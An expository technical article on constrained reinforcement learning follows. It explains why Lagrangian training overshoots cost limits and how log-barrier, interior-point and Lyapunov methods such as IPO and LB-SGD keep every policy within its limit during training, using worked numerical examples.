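# Barrier, interior-point and Lyapunov methods for keeping a reinforcement-learning policy within its cost limits throughout training

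## Cost limits, and what it means to respect them during training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, a cost, and a limit that the cost must not exceed. For example, a robot may have to reach a target without wearing out its joints, and a language model may have to give helpful answers while keeping its rate of harmful ones low. Most algorithms for such problems move above and below the limit during training and settle under it only at the end, if at all. Barrier, interior-point and Lyapunov methods are designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit too. This matters when training itself has consequences. A robot learning on real hardware can break it, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration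 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a language model's policies in the middle of training.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step t the agent observes a state s_t and chooses an action a_t. It receives a reward r(s_t, a_t) and incurs a cost c(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* π is the agent's rule of choice: for every state it gives the probability of each action. One run from a starting state is an episode, or trajectory. Since both the actions and the environment are random, the same policy produces different totals from one episode to the next, and the theory therefore works with averages:

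J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

For a policy π, J_R(π) is the expected return and J_C(π) is the expected cumulative cost. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

A policy is *feasible* if its true expected cost is at or below every limit, and *strictly feasible* if it is below all of them. The feasible policies form the feasible set. A policy's *margin* is the distance d − J_C(π). Some theoretical papers instead state the constraint as a utility that must not fall below a threshold, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

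A small example shows most of what can go wrong. In each episode an agent chooses once between a short path through a hazard, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a long path around it, with reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0.2. A policy is a single number q, the probability of taking the short path, so J_R = J_C = q and the margin is 0.2 − q. The feasible set runs from q = 0 to q = 0.2, and the best feasible policy is q = 0.2. This policy lies on the boundary of the feasible set, so any algorithm that looks for it has to move towards the boundary. It is also random, since always taking the short path is infeasible and never taking it earns nothing. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP is in general stochastic, unlike in the unconstrained problem.

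### How training changes a policy

A policy is usually a neural network or some other function with adjustable parameters θ. A policy-gradient algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the gradient of J_R, which is the direction in parameter space in which J_R rises fastest, and takes a step that way. The step makes actions more probable in proportion to the rewards that followed them. The same calculation with costs in place of rewards estimates the gradient of J_C. Both estimates are averages over a finite batch, so they have sampling error.

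A gradient is informative only near the current policy, so a large update can produce a much worse one. Many algorithms therefore impose a *trust region*, a bound on how far one update may move the policy. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which reflects how much the new action probabilities differ from the old. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, looks for the best update that stays within the trust region and, by a local estimate, keeps the cost under d. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, observe that CPO's safety guarantee relies on exact gradients, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have.

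### Why Lagrangian training overshoots

The most common approach turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as learned during training. Training alternates between two updates. The policy takes a step that raises L, and the multiplier then changes by λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)) with some step size α. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it has cost to spare. Programmers can add this to a standard algorithm with few changes to the code, which explains much of its popularity.

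If the multiplier λ starts at zero, the update rule puts no penalty on cost until the policy has exceeded the limit, because only an excess can raise λ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, expand the rule over many steps and get a multiplier equal to its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations. Control engineers call this integral control and know that it lags. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, drew the connection and showed cost and multiplier oscillating throughout a training run, a quarter of a cycle out of phase. They add that the standard convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which lengthens the delay.

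For the short-path agent the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)q + 0.2λ, so its slope in q is 1 − λ. Suppose that each update moves q by 0.1 times this slope and λ by 0.5 times the excess cost, and that both start at zero. After two updates q is at the limit of 0.2, and the third takes it over while λ is still zero. Now λ must pass 1 before q can fall, which happens at the tenth update, when q has reached 0.73. But λ keeps growing for as long as q is above 0.2, and it has reached 2.4 by the time q is back under the limit at update 17. By then, fourteen policies in a row have been infeasible. The excessive λ then pushes q down to zero, where it stays for fifteen updates, with no reward, until λ falls below 1 and the cycle starts again. In continuous time, and away from the bounds on q and λ, these updates follow the equation of a pendulum without friction. Updating λ faster narrows the swing but does not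 stop it. In richer problems, curvature in J_R and J_C can damp the oscillation, but this example has no curvature.

Knowing the right multiplier in advance would not help either. At λ = 1 every value of q gives the same Lagrangian, 0.2; just below 1 the maximiser is q = 1, and just above 1 it is q = 0, so no multiplier makes q = 0.2 the unique maximiser. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem can arise in ordinary tasks, such as when an agent must divide its time between two places it monitors. The paper also proves that if the alternating updates to the policy and multiplier continue forever, the agent's long-run average behaviour meets the constraints. This does not guarantee that the policy at any particular step is near-optimal.

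Zhang and colleagues measured how often policies exceeded the cost limit during training on simulated tasks from a standard benchmark. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, the plain multiplier left the policy above the limit for 68% of training on a task called CarPush and 81% on RacecarGoal. Stooke and colleagues' method, which also adjusts the multiplier according to the size of the current violation and how fast cost is changing, reduced these figures to 62% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues' own controller, which also estimates disturbances and cancels them, reduced them to 42% and 47%, and to 29% and 34% with another base algorithm. These are real gains, but the rates are still far from zero. Giving every state its own multiplier, produced by a neural network, does not remove the delay either, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement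 Learning* (2026) reports that the network makes the oscillation worse.

*ReLOAD* (2023) argues informally that limits near the ends of the possible cost range seldom cause oscillation. With d = 0, the excess is never negative, so λ never falls and the policy ends up minimising cost. The short-path agent would still overshoot, but once instead of repeatedly.

### Five promises

Papers on CMDPs use "constraint satisfaction" for at least five guarantees of very different strength. Each is described below for a run that produces policies π_1 to π_T, along with the behaviour it would still allow in the short-path example.

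| Promise | Condition | What it allows when d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation at most ε | mean of J_C(π_t) − d is at most ε | q alternating between 0 and 0.4 + 2ε |
| Average violation zero | mean of J_C(π_t) − d is at most 0 | q alternating between 0 and 0.4 |
| Feasible last policy | J_C(π_T) ≤ d | any q at all before the last update |
| Feasible at every update | J_C(π_t) ≤ d for every t | q = 0.2 throughout, so one episode in five crosses the hazard |
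| No violation in any episode | total cost of each single episode ≤ d | q = 0 only |

Guarantees on average cost are weak because overcautious episodes can cancel out violations in others. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe an algorithm whose policies alternate between too cautious and too costly. Its summed violation can be exactly zero even though every second episode is unsafe. As they remark, driving a vehicle overcautiously does not make up for driving it into a wall the time before. They therefore propose summing only the positive parts of the violations. A good bound on that sum implies low violation in most episodes but still allows some bad ones. Average guarantees also tend to apply to a *mixture policy*, which stores all the policies from the run and draws one at random whenever it has to act. Lu and colleagues object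 that any single stored policy may break the limit badly.

When a policy is trained in a simulator and only the final version is deployed, only that version needs to respect the cost limits. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees a near-optimal policy with zero violation after a bounded number of episodes, and allows violations during training as long as they stay within acceptable bounds.

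Barrier and Lyapunov methods aim for a stricter goal, feasibility at every update. Stooke and colleagues formalised this as maximising the return of policy π_k subject to J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every policy π_m up to and including π_k. Ni and Kamgarpour call this property *safe exploration*. The reason for requiring it, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states, is that poor reward is tolerable while the agent learns, but safety must hold throughout. Because the agent has to estimate J_C from samples, the guarantee usually holds only with high probability.

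Whether training respects the limit also depends on which policies one counts. Some algorithms estimate a gradient by running slightly perturbed copies of the current policy, and if that policy has q = 0.2, a copy with q = 0.21 is infeasible. Chen and colleagues therefore require every policy the algorithm executes to be feasible, including the copies. In their experiments, their barrier method never crossed the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline crossed it repeatedly but came closer to the best attainable reward.

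### What a limit on expected cost leaves out

A policy that is feasible at every update can still have terrible episodes. The short-path agent at q = 0.2 respects its limit but goes through the hazard every fifth time. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the cost of episodes during training on a simulated driving task. Under CPO the mean was 16.75, but a tenth of the episodes cost 53 or more and the worst hundredth cost 73 or more. The paper's own method aims to keep every episode within budget, almost surely, and on this task its costs at both quantiles were zero. Where one bad episode is a catastrophe, the designer needs that per-episode guarantee rather than an expected-cost limit. Where harm accumulates, as with wear or energy use, the average may be what matters.

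The other gap is in the cost function itself, because J_C includes only what the designer chose to count. Suppose the long path in the example crosses a flower bed and nobody assigned a cost to this. Then q = 0 has the largest possible margin but ruins the flowers in every episode. Barrier and Lyapunov functions can't correct the omission because they take the cost as given. Learning the cost from people's judgements introduces other difficulties. *TraCeS* (2025) infers costs from labels on whole trajectories, and in its training curves the policy comes under the true limit only gradually, since it has to learn what the limit refers to. Chen and colleagues avoid a learned model of reward or cost, which may be misspecified, and estimate the margin directly from evaluators' verdicts on whether a response is harmless, so feasibility depends on those evaluators' judgement.

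The word "barrier" has two meanings in this literature. In control theory, a barrier function is a function of the *state*. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses one that is at most b at the start, is at least B in every unsafe state, and rises by at most k per step in expectation. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (b + kT)/B. With b = 0.1, B = 1, k = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.2. During exploration, the algorithm checks individual actions against this function and replaces the unsafe ones. Shielding, a related but stricter method, disables every action that leads to an unsafe state. A log barrier is instead a function of the *policy*. It depends only on d − J_C(π), so it cannot block an action in a particular state.

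If an episode ends when the agent enters an unsafe state, and the only cost is 1 on entry, then the undiscounted J_C equals the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) also lists a reachability constraint among its examples of a CMDP. Majumdar and colleagues' further claim that a limit on this probability cannot be written as a limit on additive cost therefore seems too strong. The two kinds of barrier may bound the same quantity, though they differ in where they act.

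### Two borrowed ideas

Interior-point methods come from numerical optimisation, where they solve problems with inequality constraints by moving through the interior of the feasible region. They add a term to the objective, usually the logarithm of the margin, that falls to minus infinity at the boundary. The push away from the limit therefore grows as the margin shrinks, before any violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero stays there until the limit is violated. As the weight of the added term decreases, the best point of the modified problem moves through the interior towards the best point of the original one. In the example, q would climb towards 0.2 and stop short of it. The method needs a strictly feasible starting point and steps small enough not to jump the boundary, and Ni and Kamgarpour identify choosing the step size as the hard part.

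Lyapunov functions come from the study of stability in control theory. For example, if a physical system loses energy in every state, its energy can never rise above its starting level, and one can prove this without following a single trajectory. A condition checked at each state therefore guarantees something about the whole trajectory. This is useful in a CMDP, where the cost limit applies to whole trajectories but the agent chooses its actions one state at a time. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had used hand-made Lyapunov functions to keep a system stable. Chow and colleagues were the first to use them for the constraints of a CMDP. Their function bounds the cost still to come from each state, and they construct it by linear programming from a baseline policy already known to be feasible.

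## The log-barrier objective and Interior-point Policy Optimization

Interior-point methods keep a policy within its cost limit by changing the objective. Ideally, they would add a penalty that is zero for every feasible policy and minus infinity for every other. Maximising J_R plus this penalty has the same solution as the constrained problem, because the penalty changes nothing for feasible policies and no reward can outweigh it for infeasible ones.

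A gradient-based algorithm cannot use such a penalty, which is flat inside the feasible set and drops vertically at the limit, where it has no gradient. For the short-path agent, whose policy is the probability q of taking the hazardous path, the slope of the penalised objective is 1 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.1999, so the penalty does not slow the agent down before it crosses the limit of 0.2.

The log barrier is a smooth substitute. For one constraint, the new objective is

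B(π) = J_R(π) + η log(d − J_C(π))

where log is the natural logarithm and the barrier parameter η is a positive number. With several constraints, each limit gets its own logarithm. A small η gives a curve that is nearly flat over most of the feasible set and plunges close to the limit, much like the ideal penalty.

The logarithm falls slowly as the margin shrinks. With η = 0.05, cutting the margin from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the objective by only 0.23. Over the same range, the slope, which is η divided by the margin, rises from 0.5 to 50. This slope pushes the policy back from the limit long before the penalty becomes large.

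Changing the units of cost, such as counting in dozens instead of single units, scales every margin by the same factor and so changes the logarithm only by a constant. Multiplying all rewards by ten, however, can change the best policy unless η is also multiplied by ten. Unlike the ideal penalty, which is flat within the feasible set, the logarithm favours a wider margin everywhere in the set, though less strongly far from the limit.

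### A multiplier set by the margin

For m constraints with limits d_1 to d_m, the gradient of the barrier objective is

∇B = ∇J_R − Σ_i [η / (d_i − J_Ci)] ∇J_Ci

The gradient of the Lagrangian is ∇J_R − Σ_i λ_i ∇J_Ci. It equals the gradient of the barrier objective if λ_i = η / (d_i − J_Ci), so a gradient ascent step on the barrier objective is a Lagrangian step with a particular rule for the multiplier. This multiplier depends only on the current margin, d_i − J_Ci, and not on past violations, so it rises as the policy nears the limit and falls as soon as the policy moves away.

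For the short-path agent, B = q + η log(0.2 − q), with slope 1 − η/(0.2 − q). The slope is zero at q = 0.2 − η, and the implied multiplier there is η/η = 1. A constant multiplier of 1 could not single out a policy, but the barrier can, because its multiplier varies with q. Below the optimum the multiplier is less than 1 and q rises; above it the multiplier is more than 1 and q falls. Suppose η = 0.05 and each update moves q by 0.02 times the slope, starting from zero. After fourteen updates q has reached 0.143, and it then levels off at 0.15 without ever crossing the limit. (Longer steps could carry it across.)

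OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, implements the barrier in just this way. Its code divides a constant by the margin, which is the cost limit minus the average cost of recent episodes, and uses the result as the penalty weight on cost in the policy update. When the average cost is above the limit, the formula gives a negative weight, which would reward the agent for incurring more cost. In that case the code uses a fixed maximum weight instead, as it does when the margin is so small that the formula exceeds that maximum. The barrier in this implementation is therefore finite. The weight is also computed from episodes already run, so it does not rise as the new policy moves towards the limit within an update.

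### The central path

Each value of η has its own best policy, and as η shrinks, these policies trace a curve called the central path. In the short-path example, the curve starts at q = 0 when η = 0.2, passes through q = 0.15 at η = 0.05 and q = 0.18 at η = 0.02, and approaches q = 0.2 as η approaches zero.

*Interior-point methods*, a chapter of the textbook *Convex Optimization* by Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe, explains the path in terms of forces on a particle. One force pulls the particle towards better values of the objective, while each constraint repels it more strongly the closer it comes. The particle rests where the forces balance. Weakening the repulsion relative to the pull moves this resting point closer to the boundary, but it stays inside the feasible region for any positive η.

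At the exact solution of a constrained problem, the multiplier λ times the margin is zero. Either the policy uses up the whole limit, or the multiplier is zero because the limit does not bind. On the central path this product is η, which Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel call "approximate complementary slackness" in their *Convex Optimization* lecture slides. The barrier therefore leaves a margin of η/λ unused, which is narrow where allowing slightly more cost would add a lot of reward and wide where it would add little. If the short path gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the best q would be 0.2 − η/10. The margin would be a tenth as wide, but the agent would still lose η in reward.

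The classical barrier method follows the path in stages:

1. Start from a strictly feasible point and a fairly large η.
2. Find the best point for that η.
3. Divide η by a constant factor, with 10 to 20 a typical choice, and repeat from the point just found.
4. Stop when m times η is below the accuracy required.

Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick proposed this method in the 1960s. One could instead choose a small η at once and solve a single problem. *Interior-point methods* says this can work for small problems with good starting points and moderate accuracy, but is "rarely, if ever, used". The single problem is difficult because, when η is small, the slope of the objective changes very rapidly near the boundary. At the short-path optimum, the slope of B falls by 1/η for each unit of q, or 20 when η = 0.05 and 50 when η = 0.02, so a gradient step that suits η = 0.05 is too long for η =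 0.02.

This advice does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The textbook algorithm solves each stage with Newton's method, which uses exact second derivatives and typically needs only tens of iterations in total. A policy-gradient algorithm has only noisy estimates of first derivatives, and each estimate requires running episodes. It may reach only moderate accuracy, and finishing a stage before shrinking η may take many episodes.

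Another argument for following the path is specific to policies. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) point out in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that the boundary of the feasible set is usually curved and non-convex in policy space. If a policy reaches the boundary early in training, it may get stuck there at a feasible local optimum with poor reward. A policy that stays well inside at first has more freedom to find a good region before it approaches the limit. A small η fixed from the start loses this advantage, because the barrier has little effect until the policy is close to the boundary.

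### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Log barriers were used in policy optimisation before anyone applied them to a cost limit. Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, used one to limit the size of each update. They modified the version of PPO that penalises the KL divergence between the old and new policies, replacing the penalty with the logarithm of the distance left before the divergence reaches its bound. In practice, they substituted a simpler measure for the KL divergence. Their algorithm had a better final reward than PPO in 34 of 49 Atari games. These problems had no costs, and an update was "feasible" if it did not move the policy too far.

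Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, then put the barrier on the cost limits of a CMDP. Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, starts from PPO's clipped objective. For each action in a batch of episodes, PPO takes the ratio r of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and an estimate A of how much better the action was than the old policy's average in that state. It would like to maximise the average of r·A, which makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. To discourage large changes, the clipped objective L_CLIP removes any further gain once r leaves a fixed band around 1. IPO adds one barrier per constraint:

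L_IPO(θ) = L_CLIP(θ) + (1/t) Σ_i log(d_i − J_Ci(π_θ))

θ stands for the policy's parameters and t is 1/η, so a large t means a weak barrier. In each iteration the algorithm collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy, estimates the advantages A and the costs J_Ci, and updates θ with a standard first-order optimiser such as Adam. It needs neither a separate multiplier update nor the second-order derivatives that CPO uses. The constraints can limit a discounted total cost, which is what J_C denotes in most of this literature, or an average cost per step.

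IPO keeps t fixed throughout training, so despite its name, it aims at one point on the central path instead of following the path to the constrained optimum. Milosevic and colleagues cite it as a practical example of the bias left by a fixed penalty. Even after unlimited training, the short-path agent would stay at q = 0.2 − 1/t. Raising t shrinks this bias but makes the problem harder. *CSPO* (2026), which restates IPO's objective, likewise notes that a larger t approximates the hard limit better but steepens the gradients near it.

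### How much reward the barrier gives up

The main theorem in *IPO* bounds the loss from this bias by m/t, where m is the number of constraints. The proof is the standard one from convex optimisation. Let F be the objective without the barrier, and let θ* be the parameters that maximise F plus the barrier. At θ* the gradient is zero:

∇F − Σ_i λ_i ∇J_Ci = 0, with λ_i = 1 / (t × margin_i)

This is also the condition for θ* to be a stationary point of the Lagrangian with the multipliers λ_i held constant. Suppose that θ* in fact maximises this Lagrangian. Its value there is

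F(θ*) + Σ_i λ_i × margin_i = F(θ*) + m/t

because each product λ_i × margin_i is exactly 1/t, whatever the margin. Now take any other feasible policy. Its margins and the multipliers are all at least zero, so its F cannot exceed its Lagrangian, which in turn cannot exceed the maximum, F(θ*) + m/t. Therefore no feasible policy beats θ* by more than m/t.

The short-path example meets the bound exactly. The barrier optimum is q = 0.15 with t = 20 and q = 0.18 with t = 50. The best feasible policy has q = 0.2, so the losses are 0.05 and 0.02, both equal to 1/t. With two constraints, the bound would be twice as large for the same t.

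The theorem's wording differs slightly from what its proof establishes. The theorem bounds the gap between the constrained optimum and "the objective of IPO", which includes the barrier term, but the proof bounds the gap only for F(θ*), which is the more useful quantity. For t = 20, the objective of IPO at q = 0.15 is 0.15 + 0.05 log 0.05, or about 0.0002. This is 0.2 below the constrained optimum, four times the stated bound.

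The serious gap is the assumption that θ* maximises the Lagrangian, which Liu and colleagues infer from the zero gradient. The inference is valid under the textbook's assumptions of a concave objective and convex costs, but a neural network's expected return is generally not concave in its parameters, nor is its expected cost convex. Suppose the short-path agent had a parameter θ, and as θ increased, q rose to 0.05, dipped, and then rose again. Gradient ascent could stop at the first peak, where ∇B is zero. With t = 20, the implied multiplier there is 0.05/0.15, or one third, and with that multiplier the Lagrangian is largest at q = 1, not 0.05. The loss is 0.15, three times the bound. A global maximum of the barrier objective would avoid this problem, but training isn't guaranteed to find one.

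Part of the theorem still holds if policies are represented by their occupancy measures, as in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected return and cost are both linear in these shares. The set of possible occupancy measures is also convex, since any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. The barrier objective is then the sum of a linear function and the logarithms of linear functions, which makes it concave. The argument above therefore applies with J_R as the objective, and the best barrier policy among *all* policies loses at most m/t in true expected return. Paternain and colleagues also show that a network flexible enough to approximate any policy closely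 can keep the duality gap small. But training adjusts the network's parameters, not the shares, so it can still stop at a bad stationary point.

Ni and Kamgarpour address the parameters directly. Under assumptions about the class of policies, they prove that for any θ in the feasible set

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_θ) ≤ mη + [√e / (1 − γ)] × (1 + Σ_i η/margin_i) + K ‖∇B‖

where π* is the best feasible policy. The first term is the familiar m/t. In the second, e measures how poorly the policy class can represent the improvements that the best policy would need, and the sum is the total of the implied multipliers. For a sufficiently rich class e can be zero. The last term depends on the length of the barrier gradient and vanishes at a stationary point. So for a rich class, every stationary point is within mη of the best feasible return, with no appeal to convexity.

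The factor K is finite only if the policy stays random enough. Suppose the short-path agent sets q by the logistic function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as a network with two actions typically would. The slope of B with respect to θ is then q(1 − q)(1 − η/(0.2 − q)). At q = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the slope is about 0.0007, so B is almost flat even though the agent is missing nearly all the reward it could earn. Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies, including those computed by neural networks, violate their assumption as they become nearly deterministic, and suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded set. Gaussian policies, which are common in robotics, satisfy the assumption.

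Even if the proof were flawless, the original theorem would apply to PPO's surrogate objective, L_CLIP. This surrogate uses the last policy's data to estimate how much better a new policy is than the last one, and training rebuilds it at every iteration. The theorem bounds how much the barrier reduces the surrogate when the optimiser solves one such problem exactly, but IPO takes only some gradient steps on each problem before collecting new data. Liu and colleagues promise "performance guarantees" in their abstract, and the theorem does concern reward, but it does not show that the policies produced during training are feasible.

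### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated control tasks and a grid world. They averaged each experiment's results over ten random seeds. Some experiments limited the discounted total cost and others the mean cost per step.

| Task | What earns reward | What counts as cost | Limit on discounted total | Limit on mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | collecting apples | collecting bombs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
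| Point-Circle | running around a circle | leaving a safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | running | exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | not tested |
| Mars-Rover | reaching a corner in few steps | falling into a hole | not tested | 0.01 |

The main baselines were CPO and a Lagrangian method, Primal-Dual Optimization (PDO). PDO used the same clipped objective as IPO, so the two differed mainly in how they handled the constraint. PPO and its predecessor TRPO, both run without constraints, served as reference points.

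On the three tasks with discounted limits, IPO finished with more reward and less cost than CPO, though CPO converged faster. Some of this difference may arise because CPO builds on TRPO and IPO on PPO. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but varied much more during training. It did worst on Point-Circle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate. On HalfCheetah-Safe, PDO met the limit but had the lowest reward. On the tasks with mean limits, where CPO does not apply, IPO met every limit, while PDO sometimes converged to a policy that violated one.

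IPO also met two limits at once in a version of Point-Gather with bombs and mines. It did so in three settings, the strictest allowing on average 0.04 bombs and 0.06 mines per episode. In a test that added random noise to the effects of the agent's actions, IPO still reached a satisfactory policy at a noise scale of 0.5.

These results are good evidence that a barrier can lead to a feasible final policy with high reward, but much weaker evidence that policies stay feasible during training. An average over ten seeds can be below the limit while individual runs are above it. In Point-Gather, training also began outside the feasible set, since the untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, eight times the limit.

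The most revealing experiment loosened the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 to 1. Both IPO and CPO then earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts, but CPO ended near 1 bomb per episode, more than the untrained policy, and IPO near 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that CPO always pushes its cost up to the limit. A simpler explanation is that 0.25 and 1 are both feasible, and the CMDP assigns no value to unused margin, while the barrier does. In Point-Gather, bombs earn nothing, so the agent could avoid them with little loss of reward. In the short-path example, reward and cost rise together, so keeping extra margin reduces reward at every t.

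The user must still choose t. Liu and colleagues found that a larger t raised both reward and cost and slowed convergence. The first two effects are expected from the central path, since a weaker barrier lets the policy settle closer to the limit. The slower convergence is consistent with the sharper curvature there, which forces an optimiser to take shorter effective steps. Because reward and cost both increase with t, Liu and colleagues recommend a binary search that starts with a large t, usually the highest discounted return, and adjusts it until the policy gets as much reward as possible within the limit. They report that this takes a few iterations and that the same t then works for a task even when the cost limit changes. PDO was harder to tune in their tests because its results depended on both the initial multiplier and the learning rate.

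In theory, the search should not have to lower t to bring the cost under the limit, because the exact barrier problem has a strictly feasible optimum for every positive t. If some values of t do lead to infeasible policies in practice, the optimiser has either crossed the barrier or never reached the feasible region. For a robot learning on real hardware, each trial value of t would also require another training run, which could itself break the limit.

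## Failures near the cost limit, and the step sizes that prevent them

Every maximum of the exact log-barrier objective lies strictly inside the feasible set, but training moves toward a maximum in many finite steps, each calculated from a limited batch of episodes. Any of these steps can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. To keep every policy feasible, an algorithm has to control its step sizes as well as its objective.

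### How an update gets past the barrier

The simplest failure is a step that is too long. Suppose the short-path agent, whose limit is q = 0.2, is at q = 0.1 with η = 0.02. The slope of the barrier objective there is 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8, so a fixed step size of 0.2 raises q by 0.16, to 0.26, which is over the limit. The barrier is infinitely steep at the limit, but this doesn't prevent the overshoot, because a gradient step depends only on the slope at its starting point.

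Once the policy is outside the feasible set, the barrier term pushes it further out. At q = 0.26 the logarithm is undefined, but the formula for the slope still gives 1 − 0.02/(−0.06), or 1.33. Since this is positive, the next step takes the agent to q = 0.53.

A shorter step would have worked from q = 0.1. But the slope grows without bound near the limit, so any fixed step size is far too long for some feasible policies. At q = 0.199, a step size of only 0.02 would move the agent back to q = 0. With several constraints, a jump like that can make the policy violate a different limit.

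Sampling error also distorts the multiplier, because the agent has to estimate its margin from episodes. Suppose it runs 100 episodes at q = 0.15 with η = 0.05, and subtracts the share that cross the hazard from 0.2. The true margin is 0.05, so the correct multiplier, η divided by the margin, is 1. If 19 episodes cross the hazard instead of the expected 15, the estimated margin is 0.01 and the multiplier is 5. If only 11 cross it, the estimated margin is 0.09 and the multiplier is 0.56. Equal errors in opposite directions therefore do not cancel, and the multiplier averages about 1.3 over all batches with a positive estimated margin.

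Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem in general in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The estimated barrier gradient divides the estimated cost gradient by the estimated margin, so it is biased even if both estimates are unbiased. It can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Their bound on the bias grows as one over the square of the margin.

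If exactly 20 of the 100 episodes cross the hazard, the estimated margin is zero and the multiplier is infinite. If 21 cross it, the multiplier is −5, which rewards the agent for incurring cost. By the binomial distribution, a batch contains 20 or more crossings about 11% of the time at q = 0.15 and 34% of the time at q = 0.18. The policy is feasible in all of these cases, and only the estimate is wrong. These two values of q are the barrier optima for η = 0.05 and η = 0.02, so the smaller η raises the reward by 0.03 but triples the rate of unusable estimates. At q = 0.18, the agent would need about 600 episodes per batch to bring the rate back to 11%.

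### The LB-SGD update

Usmanova and colleagues propose an algorithm called LB-SGD, for log barriers with stochastic gradient descent. It optimises an unknown function under unknown constraints when every point it tries must be feasible, and training a policy in a CMDP is one such problem. The policy parameters change by θ ← θ + h·g, where g is the estimated gradient of the barrier objective and h is a step size that the algorithm recalculates each time. One update goes as follows:

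1. Run n episodes with the current policy and estimate the margins, the reward gradient and the cost gradients.
2. Combine these into g, dividing each cost gradient by its estimated margin.
3. For each constraint i, calculate a lower confidence bound a_i on the margin. This is the estimated margin minus σ_i √(ln(1/δ)/n), where σ_i measures how noisy the cost of one episode is and δ is the accepted probability of error.
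4. For each constraint, calculate an upper confidence bound s_i on the slope, which is how fast the cost changes per unit of distance in the direction of g.
5. Calculate h from these bounds and take the step.

The step size is the smaller of two caps:

h = min { (1/‖g‖) × min_i a_i / (2s_i + √(a_i M_i)),  1/M_B }

The user must supply M_i, a smoothness constant that bounds how much the gradient of cost i can change per unit of distance. M_B bounds the curvature of the barrier objective near the current policy.

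The cap that depends on the margins keeps the next policy feasible. If an update moves the parameters by a distance D, cost i rises by at most s_i D + M_i D²/2. Substituting D = a_i / (2s_i + √(a_i M_i)) shows that this increase is at most a_i/2, half of that cost's margin. An update from a strictly feasible policy therefore always produces another strictly feasible policy.

For the short-path agent at q = 0.1 with η = 0.02, the margin is 0.1, the slope of the cost is 1, and the smoothness constant is 0 because cost is linear in q. With exact information, D can be at most 0.05, and since g = 0.8, h can be at most 0.0625. At that cap, the agent lands at q = 0.15 instead of 0.26.

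Earlier barrier methods limited each update to a distance of margin/(2L), where the Lipschitz constant L bounds the slope of the cost in every direction. LB-SGD measures the slope in the direction of the update, so it can move further when the update does not head towards the limit. If the update is parallel to the limit, that slope is zero. With a margin of 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, LB-SGD then allows a distance of 0.1, compared with 0.005 under the older rule.

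The other cap, 1/M_B, ensures progress. A step can be feasible and still so long that it overshoots the peak of the barrier objective and lowers it. As long as the margins at most halve, the curvature cannot exceed

M_B = M_0 + 10η Σ_i M_i/a_i + 8η Σ_i s_i²/a_i²

where M_0 is the smoothness constant of the expected return. At q = 0.1 this comes to 8 × 0.02/0.01 = 16, and 1/16 happens to be 0.0625 as well. At q = 0.15 the curvature cap takes over. The half-margin cap would allow a step size of 0.042, but 1/M_B is only 0.016, so the agent moves to q = 0.159. Later updates bring it steadily closer to the barrier optimum of 0.18, and near the optimum each one covers about an eighth of the remaining distance.

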